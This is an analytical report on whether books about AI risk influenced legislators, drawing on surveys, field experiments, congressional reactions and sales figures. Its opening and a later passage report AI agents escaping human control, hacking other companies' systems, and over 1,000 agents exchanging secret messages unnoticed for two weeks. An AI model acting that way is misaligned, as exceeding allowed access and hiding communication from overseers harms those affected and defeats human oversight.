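The sponsors do not credit any book. In their announcement, Sen. Sanders's office pointed to acknowledgments by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their AI had escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems. In the most alarming case, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents found a way onto the internet on their own and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, and the company took nearly two weeks to notice. The sponsors also quoted the three companies' promises to stop or pause development if it outran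 their safeguards, and presented the bill as a way to hold them to those promises. The supporters quoted in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press report (Cappelletti, 2026), were employees of AI companies. One of them, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said that the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

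A politician may have good reasons to cite a hacking incident instead of a book that influenced him, so the omission does not rule out a book's influence. Sanders's earlier statements are more useful because they show how his concern and his proposals developed.

In the summer of 2025, shortly before the book appeared, Bernie Sanders was already describing a "doomsday scenario". In Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Reveals the AI ‘Doomsday Scenario’ That Worries Top Experts*, he said that very knowledgeable people, including one he had spoken to that day, feared that humans would not be able to control AI. Late that year he told CNN about an event he had held at Georgetown University with Geoffrey Hinton. Fox News' *Sanders rails against AI* quotes him as saying that Hinton expected AI to become smarter than people soon, and that the "science fiction fear" of AI running the world was therefore "not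 quite so outrageous". His remedy at that point was a possible moratorium on new data centers.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, a speech given on 25 February 2026 and printed in the Congressional Record, Sanders (2026) began with jobs, then turned to children's friendships with chatbots and finally to what he called the existential threat. He said Hinton had told him there was a real chance of human beings losing control, and researchers he had recently met in California had told him the companies were building the plane as they flew it. He also quoted Musk, Gates and the heads of several AI companies, mostly on the end of human work. He promised a bill to stop the building of new data centers. The findings in the draft, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026), open with warnings from "leading experts and industry leaders".

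The researchers in California may well have included Yudkowsky and Soares. Their institute, MIRI, is in Berkeley, and it reports that the two of them joined other researchers in briefing Sanders early that year. If so, the speech drew partly on a conversation with two people who had written a book on AI risk, though it names no book. At the end of April, Sanders brought other scientists to the Capitol for a panel on existential risk. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026) lists among them Tegmark, who wrote *Life 3.0*, and David Krueger, the former student who had failed to convince Bengio to worry a decade earlier.

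Sanders's fear of AI owes little to *If Anyone Builds It*, which had not come out when he first voiced it. The book's influence on his proposed remedy is less clear. In the spring he proposed a moratorium on data centers, and in September he proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, which MIRI had been recommending. But he had probably already met the book's authors when he proposed the moratorium, and the ban came only after the summer's incidents. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark leads, had also called for a prohibition on superintelligence in an October 2025 statement that Hinton signed, and Sanders had consulted both men in public. The book's authors probably had some influence on him in person, alongside several others, but it is hard to see anything in the bill that only their book could explain.

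The bill has little immediate prospect of becoming law. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns on AI risk, praised the sponsors but declined to endorse the ban, asking for "a more measured approach". Cappelletti thought the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had failed to agree on much milder rules. Democrats have since won both chambers and take control in January 2027, but the bill would need the signature of President Trump, who told the United Nations in September that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

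### Congress after Jacob Coxon's post

Five days after Sanders and Casar announced their bill, a few sentences on social media had more visible effect on Congress than any of the books. Jacob Coxon, who had left his job as a researcher at Anthropic after four months and given up his shares, wrote on X on 8 September 2026 that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Several current employees publicly agreed with him. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) reports that one of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10 percent.

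By 11 September, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats and a handful of Republicans, had called for urgent action, according to Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (2026) also reported dozens, from both parties, after years of limited action. Neither article gives an exact number. The proposals varied a good deal.

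| Lawmakers | What they wanted |
|---|---|
| Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | A "kill switch" that lets a person shut down any AI system |
| Bernie Sanders (independent) and Greg Casar (Democrat) | A pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence |
| Ruben Gallego (Democrat) | A select committee on AI with members from both parties |
| Anna Paulina Luna (Republican) | A special session of Congress on AI |
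| Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | A vote on their own AI bill |

At least the first two proposals are older than Coxon's post. The post made the subject more prominent in lawmakers' minds and gave members who already had a bill a reason to bring it up. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, describes Hawley and Blumenthal pressing congressional leaders for their vote a week after the post. Despite his part in the kill-switch bill, Moran used the moment to ask for caution and said that "we need AI to flourish".

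Yudkowsky and Soares had spent most of a year telling members of Congress that AI could kill everyone. They had a bestselling book and a list of eminent endorsers, but by MIRI's account, the praise they won from members stayed mostly private. When Coxon made a similar claim, with less certainty and no supporting argument, dozens of members spoke up publicly within three days.

Part of the explanation must be who was speaking. Yudkowsky has been predicting disaster for two decades and runs no AI company, so a sceptic can dismiss his warning as a campaigner's view. Coxon had just given up valuable shares in a leading AI company, and colleagues who still worked there confirmed what he said about their beliefs. Lawmakers could find it alarming that the people building AI believed the argument, without having to judge whether it was right. The lawmakers quoted in Solender's first report do not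 mention a book.

Timing also mattered. Coxon wrote eight weeks before the midterm elections, after a summer of incidents that included the escape of the OpenAI agents. Wimbish and Dayen list later reports that Anthropic had halted research that could have produced biological weapons and that OpenAI's agents had attacked a second software service, followed by an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down. The essay came out on 12 September, so it cannot explain why members had already spoken by the 11th, but it could explain why the excitement lasted. If Coxon had published the same words a year earlier, Congress might well have ignored him too.

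The books may have contributed to this in ways no lawmaker would notice. Hubinger, for example, worked at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, before he joined Anthropic, so the institute had some connection with the people whose alarm reached Congress. But he worked there before *If Anyone Builds It* came out, which points to the institute's earlier work and writings. MIRI's briefings may also have prepared members to take Coxon seriously, much as *Human Compatible* may have prepared Bengio to react to GPT. If so, the members MIRI briefed should have responded more often than similar members it did not brief. This could be tested, because MIRI knows which offices it visited and the responses are public.

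A senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously, of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who made such extreme predictions usually undermined their own credibility. This is direct evidence against Soares's view that politicians respond best to blunt talk of extinction, but it comes from only one lawmaker, who still supported a select committee because it would save staff the trouble of learning about AI. Wimbish and Dayen, writing in the left-leaning American Prospect, thought the panic itself was the problem. They argued that Congress could use existing laws, and suspected that companies quickly spending investors' money had financial reasons to want a slowdown and permission to coordinate with one another.

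The alarm produced little legislation in the short run. The House had four days of business left before the election, and its Republican leaders planned to spend some of that time on a bill on data centers. eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) found little agreement on whether Washington should intervene, or on how to do it. Many Democrats talked about acting in 2027 if they won a majority, which they have since done. This shock was much larger than the book's publication, but it still changed what lawmakers said well before it changed any law.

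### Mentions in parliamentary records

It is hard to measure the books' reach by counting references to them in the Congressional Record or in Hansard, the record of the British Parliament, because some of their titles are also common terms. "Superintelligence" is the ordinary name of a technology as well as the title of Bostrom's book, and Christian's title has the same problem. A loose search for Bostrom's title would turn up Sanders's speech of February 2026, which discusses superintelligent AI but never refers to Bostrom.

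President Trump's use of the word "superintelligence" makes it even less useful as a clue to the book's influence. In the same speech to the United Nations, he said that he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" makes it "sound fake", and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Bostrom did much to popularize the word, so this could be an example of the diffuse route. But Bostrom used it for something that might destroy humanity, while Trump uses it for a prize in a race with China, so Trump did not adopt the book's argument even if he got the word from it indirectly.

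Of the four titles, only *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a phrase that nobody would use without meaning the book. Sherman's recommendation at the January hearing is a definite mention. Harvard Law School's notice of Soares's talk refers to others in Congress and the House of Lords but doesn't name the speakers. The context of these mentions matters more than their number, because a count would include Sherman, who already held the view for which he cited the book, and would also include any peer who brought it up to call it absurd.

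Official records can also miss influence. Sanders did not name the researchers he had met in California, so a search of his February speech for Yudkowsky or Soares would find nothing, even if they were among them. Lawmakers learn most of what they know about technical subjects in briefings, which have no published transcripts. Recording when each member first raises the loss of control over AI would reveal more than counting mentions of book titles. It would separate people like Sherman from newcomers, and show whether the newcomers took up the issue after a book, an incident or a post like Coxon's.

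### Russell as a witness

Authors can also reach officials by testifying in person, and Russell is the best case for judging whether a book leads to the invitation. In July 2023 a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee called him to give evidence on regulating AI, together with Bengio and Amodei, neither of whom had written a popular book about the risk. The subcommittee evidently wanted leading scientists and the head of an AI company, and Russell, as co-author of a standard textbook, would have qualified without *Human Compatible*. The hearing also took place almost four years after his book came out and only eight months after ChatGPT, whose release is a much better explanation of the senators' interest.

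The book may still have helped Russell get invited to testify. It made him known outside computer science as someone who could explain the problem, and a Senate aide looking for a witness who would be clear on television might have remembered it. One would have to ask the staff who drew up the witness list to confirm this.

Russell's appearance at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI is harder to attribute to his book. Musk's lawyers hired him as an expert witness at $5,000 an hour. SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial* describes him as an AI pioneer and a Berkeley computer scientist and does not mention his writing for the public. Lawyers must show that an expert has the knowledge or experience to help the court, and an academic career does that far better than a popular book. Russell also had an earlier connection to Musk, having led a research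 project funded by Musk's 2015 gift to the Future of Life Institute.

Little of Russell's testimony, as SecurityWeek reported it, comes from the central argument of *Human Compatible*. He listed dangers such as discrimination, job losses, misinformation and emotional attachment to chatbots. He also said that whichever company developed AGI first would have a very big and growing advantage, and that the "winner take all" struggle was a threat to humanity. That argument is closer to Bostrom's point about a leading project than to Russell's proposal for machines that are uncertain about human preferences. The judge's instruction to keep AI's dangers out of the trial would have left him little chance to explain that proposal.

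Unlike Russell, Soares has no university chair or textbook to recommend him, so the book served as his credential. When Sherman's office explained whom it had consulted on the bill, it identified Soares as one of the book's two authors and did not mention that he is president of MIRI. He had been meeting elected officials since 2023, so the book did not give him his first access to them, but it gave Sherman a short, respectable way to tell the public why he had asked Soares for help.

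## Surveys and experiments on whether written arguments change minds

Tallinn read Yudkowsky's essays and began giving money, while Sherman held up Yudkowsky's book after eighteen years of saying similar things. Cases like these cannot show how often written arguments change minds. A survey can ask many people the same question. In an experiment, the researcher randomly chooses who receives the argument, and the people who don't receive it show roughly what the others would have done without it.

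### What people in AI safety credit

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed 217 people, most of whom did or were interested in "longtermist" work, which aims to protect the distant future, including from AI. Rose explains in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the foundation mostly invited people its staff and advisers expected to do unusual amounts of good in their careers. Some of them worked at OpenAI.

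The foundation asked respondents in two ways what had shaped them. They first listed anything that had raised the good they expected to do above that of peers with similar abilities and backgrounds, and each chose the four most important items. They later rated 34 named influences, including organisations, authors and online forums, on a scale from hindering them a lot to helping them a lot. Respondents gave writing a minority of the credit under both methods.

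| Kind of influence | Share of credit among the 34 named influences | Share when conversations with individuals also count |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 60–70% | about 40% |
| Particular people, through direct contact | not included | about 30% |
| Books, articles and blog posts | 20–30% | about 15% |
| Local groups and discussion forums | 10–20% | about 10% |

Even 15% overstates how much writing mattered to these people, because it is a share of only the answers that Open Philanthropy could match to a particular person, organisation, author or forum. Those made up 38% of the 867 answers. The others ranged from an altruistic temperament to "my mom". Writing on the foundation's list therefore accounts for about 6% of everything respondents named.

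Bostrom did very well within that small share. Rose lists his works among the seven strongest influences, along with those of Yudkowsky and the moral philosopher Peter Singer. The other four are Bostrom's own Future of Humanity Institute, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, and local and university groups for effective altruists. Rose treats Bostrom's works as a single item, so the list doesn't separate the influence of *Superintelligence* from that of his papers. Some people he inspired could also have credited his institute rather than his works.

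However, few respondents first heard of these ideas through Bostrom's work. Open Philanthropy found that a personal contact played some part in 36% of first encounters. Only 4% of respondents, about nine people, first heard of the ideas in a school or university class, and Bostrom's work accounted for even fewer. Most of those who credited Bostrom's writing had probably heard of the subject elsewhere, so his book may have been more useful for directing people who were already interested. Some others came to the ideas through Wait But Why, a popular blog whose long post on superintelligence drew on Bostrom. They would count as readers of the blog, although part of the argument was his.

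The survey's results also depended on how questions were asked. Open Philanthropy came first or second when respondents chose from a list, but thirteenth or fifteenth when they had to think of influences themselves. The foundation knew who had given each answer, so some respondents may have chosen it out of politeness or gratitude for its grants to other organisations on the list. Rose closely examined a sample of 50 respondents and found that about 20% named one influence as most important in the first part of the survey but preferred a different one in the second.

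An executive asked whether *Superintelligence* influenced him may say yes too readily. Bill Gates's 2023 essay is better evidence, because he named the book without being asked.

The survey mostly missed people whom these ideas had driven away. Respondents were more likely to report negative feelings about influences associated with the rationalist community around Yudkowsky, and anyone his writing had put off completely would not have been invited to take part. Most of the reported effects happened between 2015 and 2018, a useful period for studying the influence of *Superintelligence* but too early for the books by Russell, Christian, or Yudkowsky and Soares.

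Newer media may have partly replaced books as a way of introducing people to ideas. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* found that 15.2% of people who joined the effective altruism movement in 2020 had first heard of it on a podcast, almost as many as had first heard of it from someone they knew.

### Whether officials read books

Open Philanthropy chose its respondents for their promise, and they had typically met these ideas at about 20. Working with the Teaching, Research and International Policy project (TRIP) at the College of William and Mary, the political scientists Paul Avey and Michael Desch surveyed a much more senior group. TRIP's *Policymaker Report 2011* describes the group as current and former senior decision-makers at the State, Defense and Homeland Security departments, the intelligence agencies and the National Security Council. Of 915 officials, 234 (about 26%) answered.

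According to LSE's *What do policymakers want* (2014), Avey and Desch found that the gap between scholars' scientific ambitions and policymakers' needs was greatest at the top of government and tended to be greater for officials with more education. They suggest that people who understand advanced methods also understand their limits. These findings concern technical scholarship, so a plainly written book might do better with a senior official than a journal article would.

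The Scholar's Stage essay *American Policy Makers Do Not Read Books*, which draws on the same survey, argues that officials seldom read books. It holds that today's strategists rely on what they learned as students forty years ago, and that the people making strategy in 2040 will rely on the books they are reading now. If so, assigning *Human Compatible* to university students could influence policy more than giving it to a senator, though the effect would take decades to appear.

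The title of that essay goes further than the survey supports. Avey and Desch asked how officials use academic social science, so an official who had read *Superintelligence* in their own time would have had little reason to mention it. Good Authority's *Measuring what policymakers want from academics* adds that the respondents were fairly senior and came overwhelmingly from the Defense Department, whereas scholarship enters government through many departments and often through junior staff.

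Later rounds reached more people but left more doubt about who had answered. TRIP's *Policymaker Surveys* records 625 respondents in the winter of 2017–18. For the next round, TRIP's *Policymaker Report 2022* gives 291 respondents out of 3,579 officials, a rate of about 8%. If half of those 291 had read a book about AI risk, the true share among all the officials could be anywhere from 4%, if nobody else had read one, to 96%, if everybody else had. Narrowing that range requires assuming that the people who replied resemble those who did not.

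Even with a better response rate, a survey of officials' own reading would miss influence that reaches them through their staff. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, point out that high-level policymakers often have no time to read research and may depend on briefings from less senior colleagues. An official whose aide has read Russell could act on Russell's argument without knowing where it came from.

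### Mayors who heard about research

The best evidence that information can change what politicians do comes from Brazil, where mayors have considerable personal power over local policy. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues ran two experiments with the country's National Confederation of Municipalities, which they describe in *How Research Affects Policy* (2021).

In one experiment, 764 local officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores. Some of them then learned what a real study of such a programme had found. On average, their new estimates fell between their original guess and the study's result, and moved further when the study was larger. About a quarter of these officials did not change their estimates. The officials were also willing to give up roughly $36 worth of tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States to find out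 a study's result. But the experiment measured changes over only a few minutes.

In the second experiment, the researchers invited 881 randomly chosen mayors at a 2016 convention to a 45-minute talk on studies showing that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. They did not invite another 937. Between 15 and 24 months later, they asked municipal staff whether their town was sending such letters. Of the towns whose mayors were not invited, 32% were. Attending the talk raised the chance that a town sent the letters by 10 percentage points.

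That effect is for the mayors who attended, 37.9% of those invited. Averaged over all invited mayors, it is about 4 points. The smaller number is the better guide for campaigners who send books to politicians' offices, since many recipients will never open them.

Hjort and colleagues considered whether the talk had only reminded mayors about unpaid taxes. If so, the mayors should also have made more use of financial rewards for paying on time, another common tool, but they did not. The researchers could not rule out that a recommendation without evidence would have worked just as well. Mayors also heard the message at an event run by an organisation they trusted, with researchers from well-known universities.

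Reminder letters are cheap, a mayor can order them alone, and about a third of towns already used them. Yudkowsky and Soares ask for an international treaty that no legislator can bring about alone and that would impose large costs on a major industry. Hjort and colleagues leave open whether a lack of information keeps politicians from adopting more difficult policies. For superintelligence, it is probably only one of several obstacles. Sherman, for example, accepted much of the argument but still dismissed a pause as unlikely.

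### How officials weigh evidence

Vivalt and Coville studied whether officials change their beliefs by the right amount when they see evidence. They ran their main experiment at workshops held by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, where government officials, aid staff and researchers meet to plan studies of development programmes. Just 162 of the 526 eligible people took part, mostly because the researchers could interview them only during breaks. Participants assigned probabilities to a range of possible effects of a programme, then saw evidence and assigned them again.

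The yardstick was Bayes's rule, the standard mathematical account of how to learn from evidence. In this setting it becomes:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (study's result − old estimate)

k = variance of old estimate ÷ (variance of old estimate + variance of study's result)

Variance measures uncertainty, and k is how far a person should move toward a study's estimate, as a fraction of the gap between it and their own. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 3 points, and a study finds 5. If the two estimates are equally uncertain, k is one half and the official's new estimate should be 4. If the study's variance is three times the official's, k is one quarter and the new estimate should be 3.5.

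Participants departed from this rule in two ways. They changed their estimates more when results were better than they had expected than when results were worse, and they paid too little attention to how precise a study was. Together, these habits could lead them to expect a programme's effect to be almost 10% larger than someone who followed the rule from the same starting point. The range in which they were 95% sure the true effect lay was also 31% too narrow. Officials began more confident than researchers despite being less familiar with the programmes, but the groups did not differ significantly in the two habits.

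The tendency to favour good news is less certain than the neglect of precision, because Hjort and colleagues found little sign of it among Brazilian officials, though their estimate was imprecise. If the tendency is real and extends to AI, officials would underreact to a book predicting human extinction. Neglect of precision could push the other way, since readers would treat a very confident forecast as firmer than the evidence for it. Nobody can work out the net effect from these experiments, because Bayes's rule requires a number for how uncertain the new evidence is, and an argument about machines that do not yet exist doesn't provide one.

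Other experiments have measured which kinds of evidence officials prefer. Nakajima (2021) offered education officials in American states and school districts studies that varied in design. The officials preferred larger studies and studies from places like their own, but did not care whether a study was a true experiment. The Brazilian officials also preferred larger studies, but did not care whether a study came from a rich or a poor country. A book on superintelligence cannot offer a large sample or a place that has already tried the policy, so it will do little to satisfy officials who look for either.

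Policymakers may give more weight to a person they trust. In *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, Vivalt, Coville and Kc asked policymakers to choose between programmes with different estimated effects on school enrolment. The policymakers would accept an estimated effect 5.0 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended the programme. This fits Open Philanthropy's finding that its respondents gave conversations about twice as much credit as writing. It also suggests that Soares's meetings with Sherman and other lawmakers may have counted for more than the copies he left with them.

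### A whole book, assigned by lottery

At least one experiment has randomly assigned officials to receive an entire book. Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021) ran it at an academy that trains Pakistan's elite civil servants and reported it in *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*. They call the participants deputy ministers, but these were about 200 newly recruited civil servants whom the government had selected by competitive examination from around 15,000 candidates.

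In October 2020 each recruit chose between *Mastering 'Metrics*, in which the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke explain how to tell causes from mere correlations, and *Mindsight*, a self-help book by Daniel Siegel. A lottery then decided which book each person got. Those who chose the econometrics book had a 60% chance of receiving it, and those who chose the self-help book had an 85% chance. The researchers could therefore compare people who had wanted the same book but got different ones, which largely removes the selection problem that makes ordinary readers hard to study.

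Every recruit then had to write two essays of about 1,500 words, one summarising the book and one applying it to their future job. Four months after the lottery, the recruits answered questions about evidence and policy. They then watched a video lecture by an author of their book, discussed it, and answered the same questions again. The World Bank's *What happens when you train senior civil servants in econometrics?* summarises how those assigned the econometrics book differed from the self-help group.

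| Outcome | After the book and essays | After the lecture and discussion as well |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of quantitative analysis, from 1 to 5 (self-help group's average: 2.7) | 0.9 points higher | 1.5 points higher |
| Would test a new policy with a randomised trial before launching it | 17 percentage points more likely | 22 percentage points more likely |
| Importance of qualitative analysis | No significant difference | No significant difference |

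These are very large effects, but the questions partly tested whether people had learned what the book teaches. Two months later, Mehmood and colleagues tested something closer to a decision. They asked the recruits to choose between deworming schoolchildren and building school computer labs, a choice that officials of similar rank faced at the time. The researchers recommended the computer labs, so that anyone trying to please them would choose those. They then showed everyone a study which found that adults dewormed as children earned 13% more per hour. Among recruits assigned the econometrics book, the share choosing deworming rose from 40% to 80%. The self-help group did not respond in this way, and some of its members moved further from the evidence.

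*Mastering 'Metrics* changed how its readers reacted to evidence that arrived months later, but the book alone did not persuade anyone to support deworming. Bengio describes a similar delay with *Human Compatible*, which he read in 2019, four years before he sounded the alarm in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. He could be misremembering the delayed effect, but the Pakistani experiment makes his account more believable because its researchers could compare readers with similar people who had not read the book.

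The recruits read under very different conditions from executives and ministers. The essays and workshop counted for 5% of the recruits' graduation requirements, the grades could affect their careers, and the best essays in each group won shopping vouchers worth up to $150. About 90% completed the assignment. Senators who read *Superintelligence* are not graded on it. The recruits were also at the start of their careers, with no public position to defend and no donors to disappoint. They were learning a method that economists widely accept, while even people who know the field well dispute the central argument of *If Anyone Builds It*.

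### Tests of messages about AI

Researchers have also tested much shorter messages about AI on the public. Critics often claim that extinction warnings distract people from present problems. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this by showing people headlines about existential risk. Hoes's summary, quoted in the blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, puts the sample at 10,800 people. Participants consistently gave priority to current threats, including bias, misinformation and job loss, over what Hoes calls "sci-fi doom". The blog post objects strongly to that phrase, but points out that it makes the result more credible, since Hoes evidently had no wish to defend people who warn of extinction.

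Gilardi concluded in the University of Zurich's announcement that public debate need not be "either-or". So a reader alarmed by Yudkowsky and Soares probably does not stop caring about the bail algorithms in *The Alignment Problem*. The result also suggests that Christian starts from dangers that most readers already take seriously and rank above the one Yudkowsky and Soares start from.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction are a poor way to mobilise the public, because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and cannot easily see themselves in a story about the end of humanity. They report from their own message tests that concern rises when messages describe harms in everyday life, such as unemployment, damaged relationships and poor mental health.

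Soares believes nearly the opposite, at least about politicians, who he thinks respond best to a blunt warning. Both views could be right about different audiences. Elected officials deal with remote dangers such as nuclear war in their work, and may find extinction easier to discuss than the public does. Coxon's post about extinction moved Congress largely because of who wrote it, which an experiment that varied only the wording would not have predicted.

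It is hard to tell whether tests of short messages overstate or understate the effect of a book. They exaggerate it in some ways, because volunteers usually answer within minutes of reading and lose nothing by reporting more worry, whereas a minister who changes position may have to explain it to a party, an industry and the press. But a headline has no room to answer objections, and the argument in *If Anyone Builds It* depends on a long chain of steps, any of which a reader could reject. People who finish a book have also spent several hours on it and may remember it much longer. In the Pakistani study, the lecture and discussion added substantially to the effect of the reading, which suggests that time spent on an argument matters.

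### How to test one of these books on officials

A researcher could adapt the Pakistani design to test *If Anyone Builds It*. They would recruit officials or their staff and randomly assign each person to receive the book, a book of similar length on another danger, or a two-page briefing that makes the same case about AI. Jacobsen's *Nuclear War: A Scenario* would be a good comparison because it also describes a catastrophe for general readers. If the AI book and the briefing had the same effect, the book's extra 200 or so pages would have made no difference.

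Participants would state their views on AI before the lottery, then again after a month, six months and two years. The questionnaire should mix questions about AI with questions on other subjects and never mention the book, because respondents to Open Philanthropy's survey gave the foundation much more credit when they saw its name. To measure behaviour, the researcher could use public records, such as the bills an official sponsors and the questions asked at hearings. The people classifying those records should not know who received which book.

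The main difficulty is that there are too few officials to study. Suppose that 10% of legislators would sponsor a bill on superintelligence without the book, and that the book raises this to 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, a researcher would need about 690 legislators in each group, but Congress has only 535 voting members. If only a third of recipients read the book, the average effect falls to less than 2 points and each group would need about 5,500. The United States has more than 7,000 state legislators, which is still too few for two groups of that size. Experiments that measure beliefs require far fewer people when the effects are large, which is why about 200 were enough for Mehmood and colleagues.

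Campaigners could run a cheaper experiment themselves. Ploughshares and its partners gave Jacobsen's book to every member of Congress in the same month, which left no comparison group. If they had sent it to a randomly chosen half of the offices in March and to the rest in September, they could have compared the two groups over the summer at almost no extra cost. MIRI could also randomize the order of its briefings. With 535 offices, such an experiment would detect only a large effect on bills, but it could also track smaller steps, such as whether an office answers a letter or asks for a meeting.

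Either experiment would measure only the book's direct effect on the offices that received it. Television interviews, newspaper reviews and colleagues' remarks would reach officials in every group, so comparing the groups would miss most of the book's effect through public debate. Staff who received the book might also pass it to offices that had not, which would make its effect look smaller than it was. Researchers could not require senators to write 1,500 words on Yudkowsky and Soares, so they would mostly learn what happens when a book arrives in a busy office, which is the situation campaigners create when they hand out copies.

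## Sales, press coverage and public opinion

One of these books can influence officials who never open it only if its argument reaches many people, some of them change their views or start to care more, and politicians notice. The evidence is fairly good for the first step and weaker for each later one.

### Copies and readers

*Superintelligence* reached 17th place on The New York Times's list of science bestsellers in August 2014. That list covered a single subject, so a book needed far fewer sales to appear on it than on the paper's main lists. In a July 2016 profile of Bostrom for the Financial Times, *Artificial intelligence: can we control it?*, Thornhill (2016) wrote that the book had "climbed into The New York Times bestseller list", without specifying the science list. Musk also recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014, which may have contributed to the sales that put it on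 the list.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached the main New York Times bestseller lists. MIRI gives its best position as 7th in nonfiction. A forum post from the time, *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, explains that this was on the combined print and e-book list, and that the book was 8th in hardcover. The Bestseller Observatory's archive, *Hardcover Nonfiction* (2025), shows it on the hardcover list for 5 October, its first week. By 12 October it had dropped out of the top 15, according to LibraryAware's *New York Times Hardcover Nonfiction Bestsellers* (2025).

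The newspaper does not publish sales figures for its list, but BookScan, which tracks most American print sales, allows an estimate. Yudkowsky and Soares's book was not among BookScan's ten bestselling nonfiction hardcovers in the week it came out (Publishers Weekly, 2025). Ninth place went to *History Matters*, a collection by the historian David McCullough, which had sold 15,205 copies by the end of the next week, 5,988 of them in that second week (Publishers Weekly, 2025). It had therefore sold about 9,200 copies by the end of the first week, and Yudkowsky and Soares must have sold fewer. In the second week their book was outside the top 25, where the last title sold 3,694 copies.

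The book sold at most about 12,900 hardcovers in the United States in its first two weeks, and possibly far fewer. The figure leaves out e-books, audiobooks and foreign sales, which could be large for a book with many readers in the technology industry.

The second week's lists also show how few copies some places required.

| Title | Place on the Times hardcover list of 12 October 2025 | BookScan print sales that week |
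|---|---|---|
| *107 Days* (Kamala Harris) | 1 | 170,124 |
| *The Book of Sheen* (Charlie Sheen) | 7 | 7,562 |
| *Against the Machine* (Paul Kingsnorth) | 11 | 4,181 |
| *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows...* (Steven Pinker) | 12 | Under 3,694 |
| *Stories From a Stranger* (Hunter Prosper) | 14 | 3,922 |
| *We the People* (Jill Lepore) | 15 | Under 3,694 |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Not listed | Under 3,694 |

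The newspaper evidently does not rank books by BookScan sales alone. A book by the comedian John Fugelsang sold 4,920 copies that week and missed the top 15, while Lepore's got in with fewer. A place near the bottom of the list is therefore a rough sign that a book sold a few thousand copies in a week. One reader of the forum post asked what being on the list implied, since the book had few Amazon reviews. Another replied that bookshops give a place on the list some weight when deciding what to stock.

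Total sales are harder to establish. In February 2026 traders on Manifold's *How many copies of Yudkowsky and Soares' book will be sold*, a prediction market that uses play money, put a 78% chance on worldwide first-year sales of 20,000 to 99,999 copies and an 18% chance on 100,000 to 499,999. The market's average forecast of about 202,000 copies is misleading because small bets on sales in the millions raise it. One trader estimated that *Superintelligence* and *Life 3.0* had each sold 50,000 to 100,000 copies in their first year, but gave no source. These figures are guesses by people who follow the subject, some of whom wanted the book to do well.

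Suppose *If Anyone Builds It* sold 100,000 copies, just above the range the traders favoured, each to a different American adult. About one in 2,700 of the country's roughly 267 million adults would then own it, and a national poll of 1,000 people would probably include no owners.

The book would have to change the minds of about 2.7 million people to move such a poll by one percentage point. Mel Robbins's self-help book *The Let Them Theory*, the country's bestselling print title of 2025, sold just over 2.8 million copies, according to Publishers Weekly's *Print book sales rose slightly in 2025* (2026). Even if Yudkowsky and Soares had sold as many copies and persuaded nearly every buyer, pollsters could barely have detected the change. If any of these books changed national opinion, it did so mainly by reaching people who had not read it.

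The book is still gaining readers. By March 2026, MIRI had announced Spanish, Italian and Bulgarian editions, and Dutch, Brazilian Portuguese and Japanese editions were due within weeks. In an online argument about the book's impact, a MIRI employee conceded that the free scenario *AI 2027* had so far had a more visible effect, but was still watching the book's sales and whether universities assigned it to students.

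### Reviews and broadcasts

Reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It* disagreed sharply. David Shariatmadari, The Guardian's nonfiction books editor, called it "as clear as its conclusions are hard to swallow" and thought anyone who cared about the future should read it. Tom Whipple, science editor of The Times of London, found the claims credible and hoped they were wrong. In The New York Times, Stephen Marche compared the book to a Scientology manual, and reading it to being trapped in a room with irritating students on their first mushroom trip. His review came out about three weeks before publication, and the book still made that newspaper's bestseller list.

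Some of the harshest criticism came from people who already knew the subject. Clara Collier reviewed the book for Asterisk, a magazine associated with effective altruism, whose readers are more likely than most to fund AI safety or work on it. She found it easier to read than the pair's earlier writing but "significantly less coherent", with premises they never fully explained. She also accused them of being unable to revise their beliefs. In The Times Literary Supplement, Marcus found the situation worrying, though much less than the authors did, and wanted readers to treat the book "with an immense amount of salt". He took a similar middle position a year later on the Sanders–Casar bill.

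Steven Levy of Wired found the book's scenarios too bizarre to believe but could not be sure they were wrong. His readers would have come away more aware of the argument and perhaps a little more worried. Marche's readers also learned that two researchers expect AI to kill everyone, but as an example of crankish thinking. A hostile review can draw attention to a warning while making people less likely to believe it, and nobody has measured which effect was larger here.

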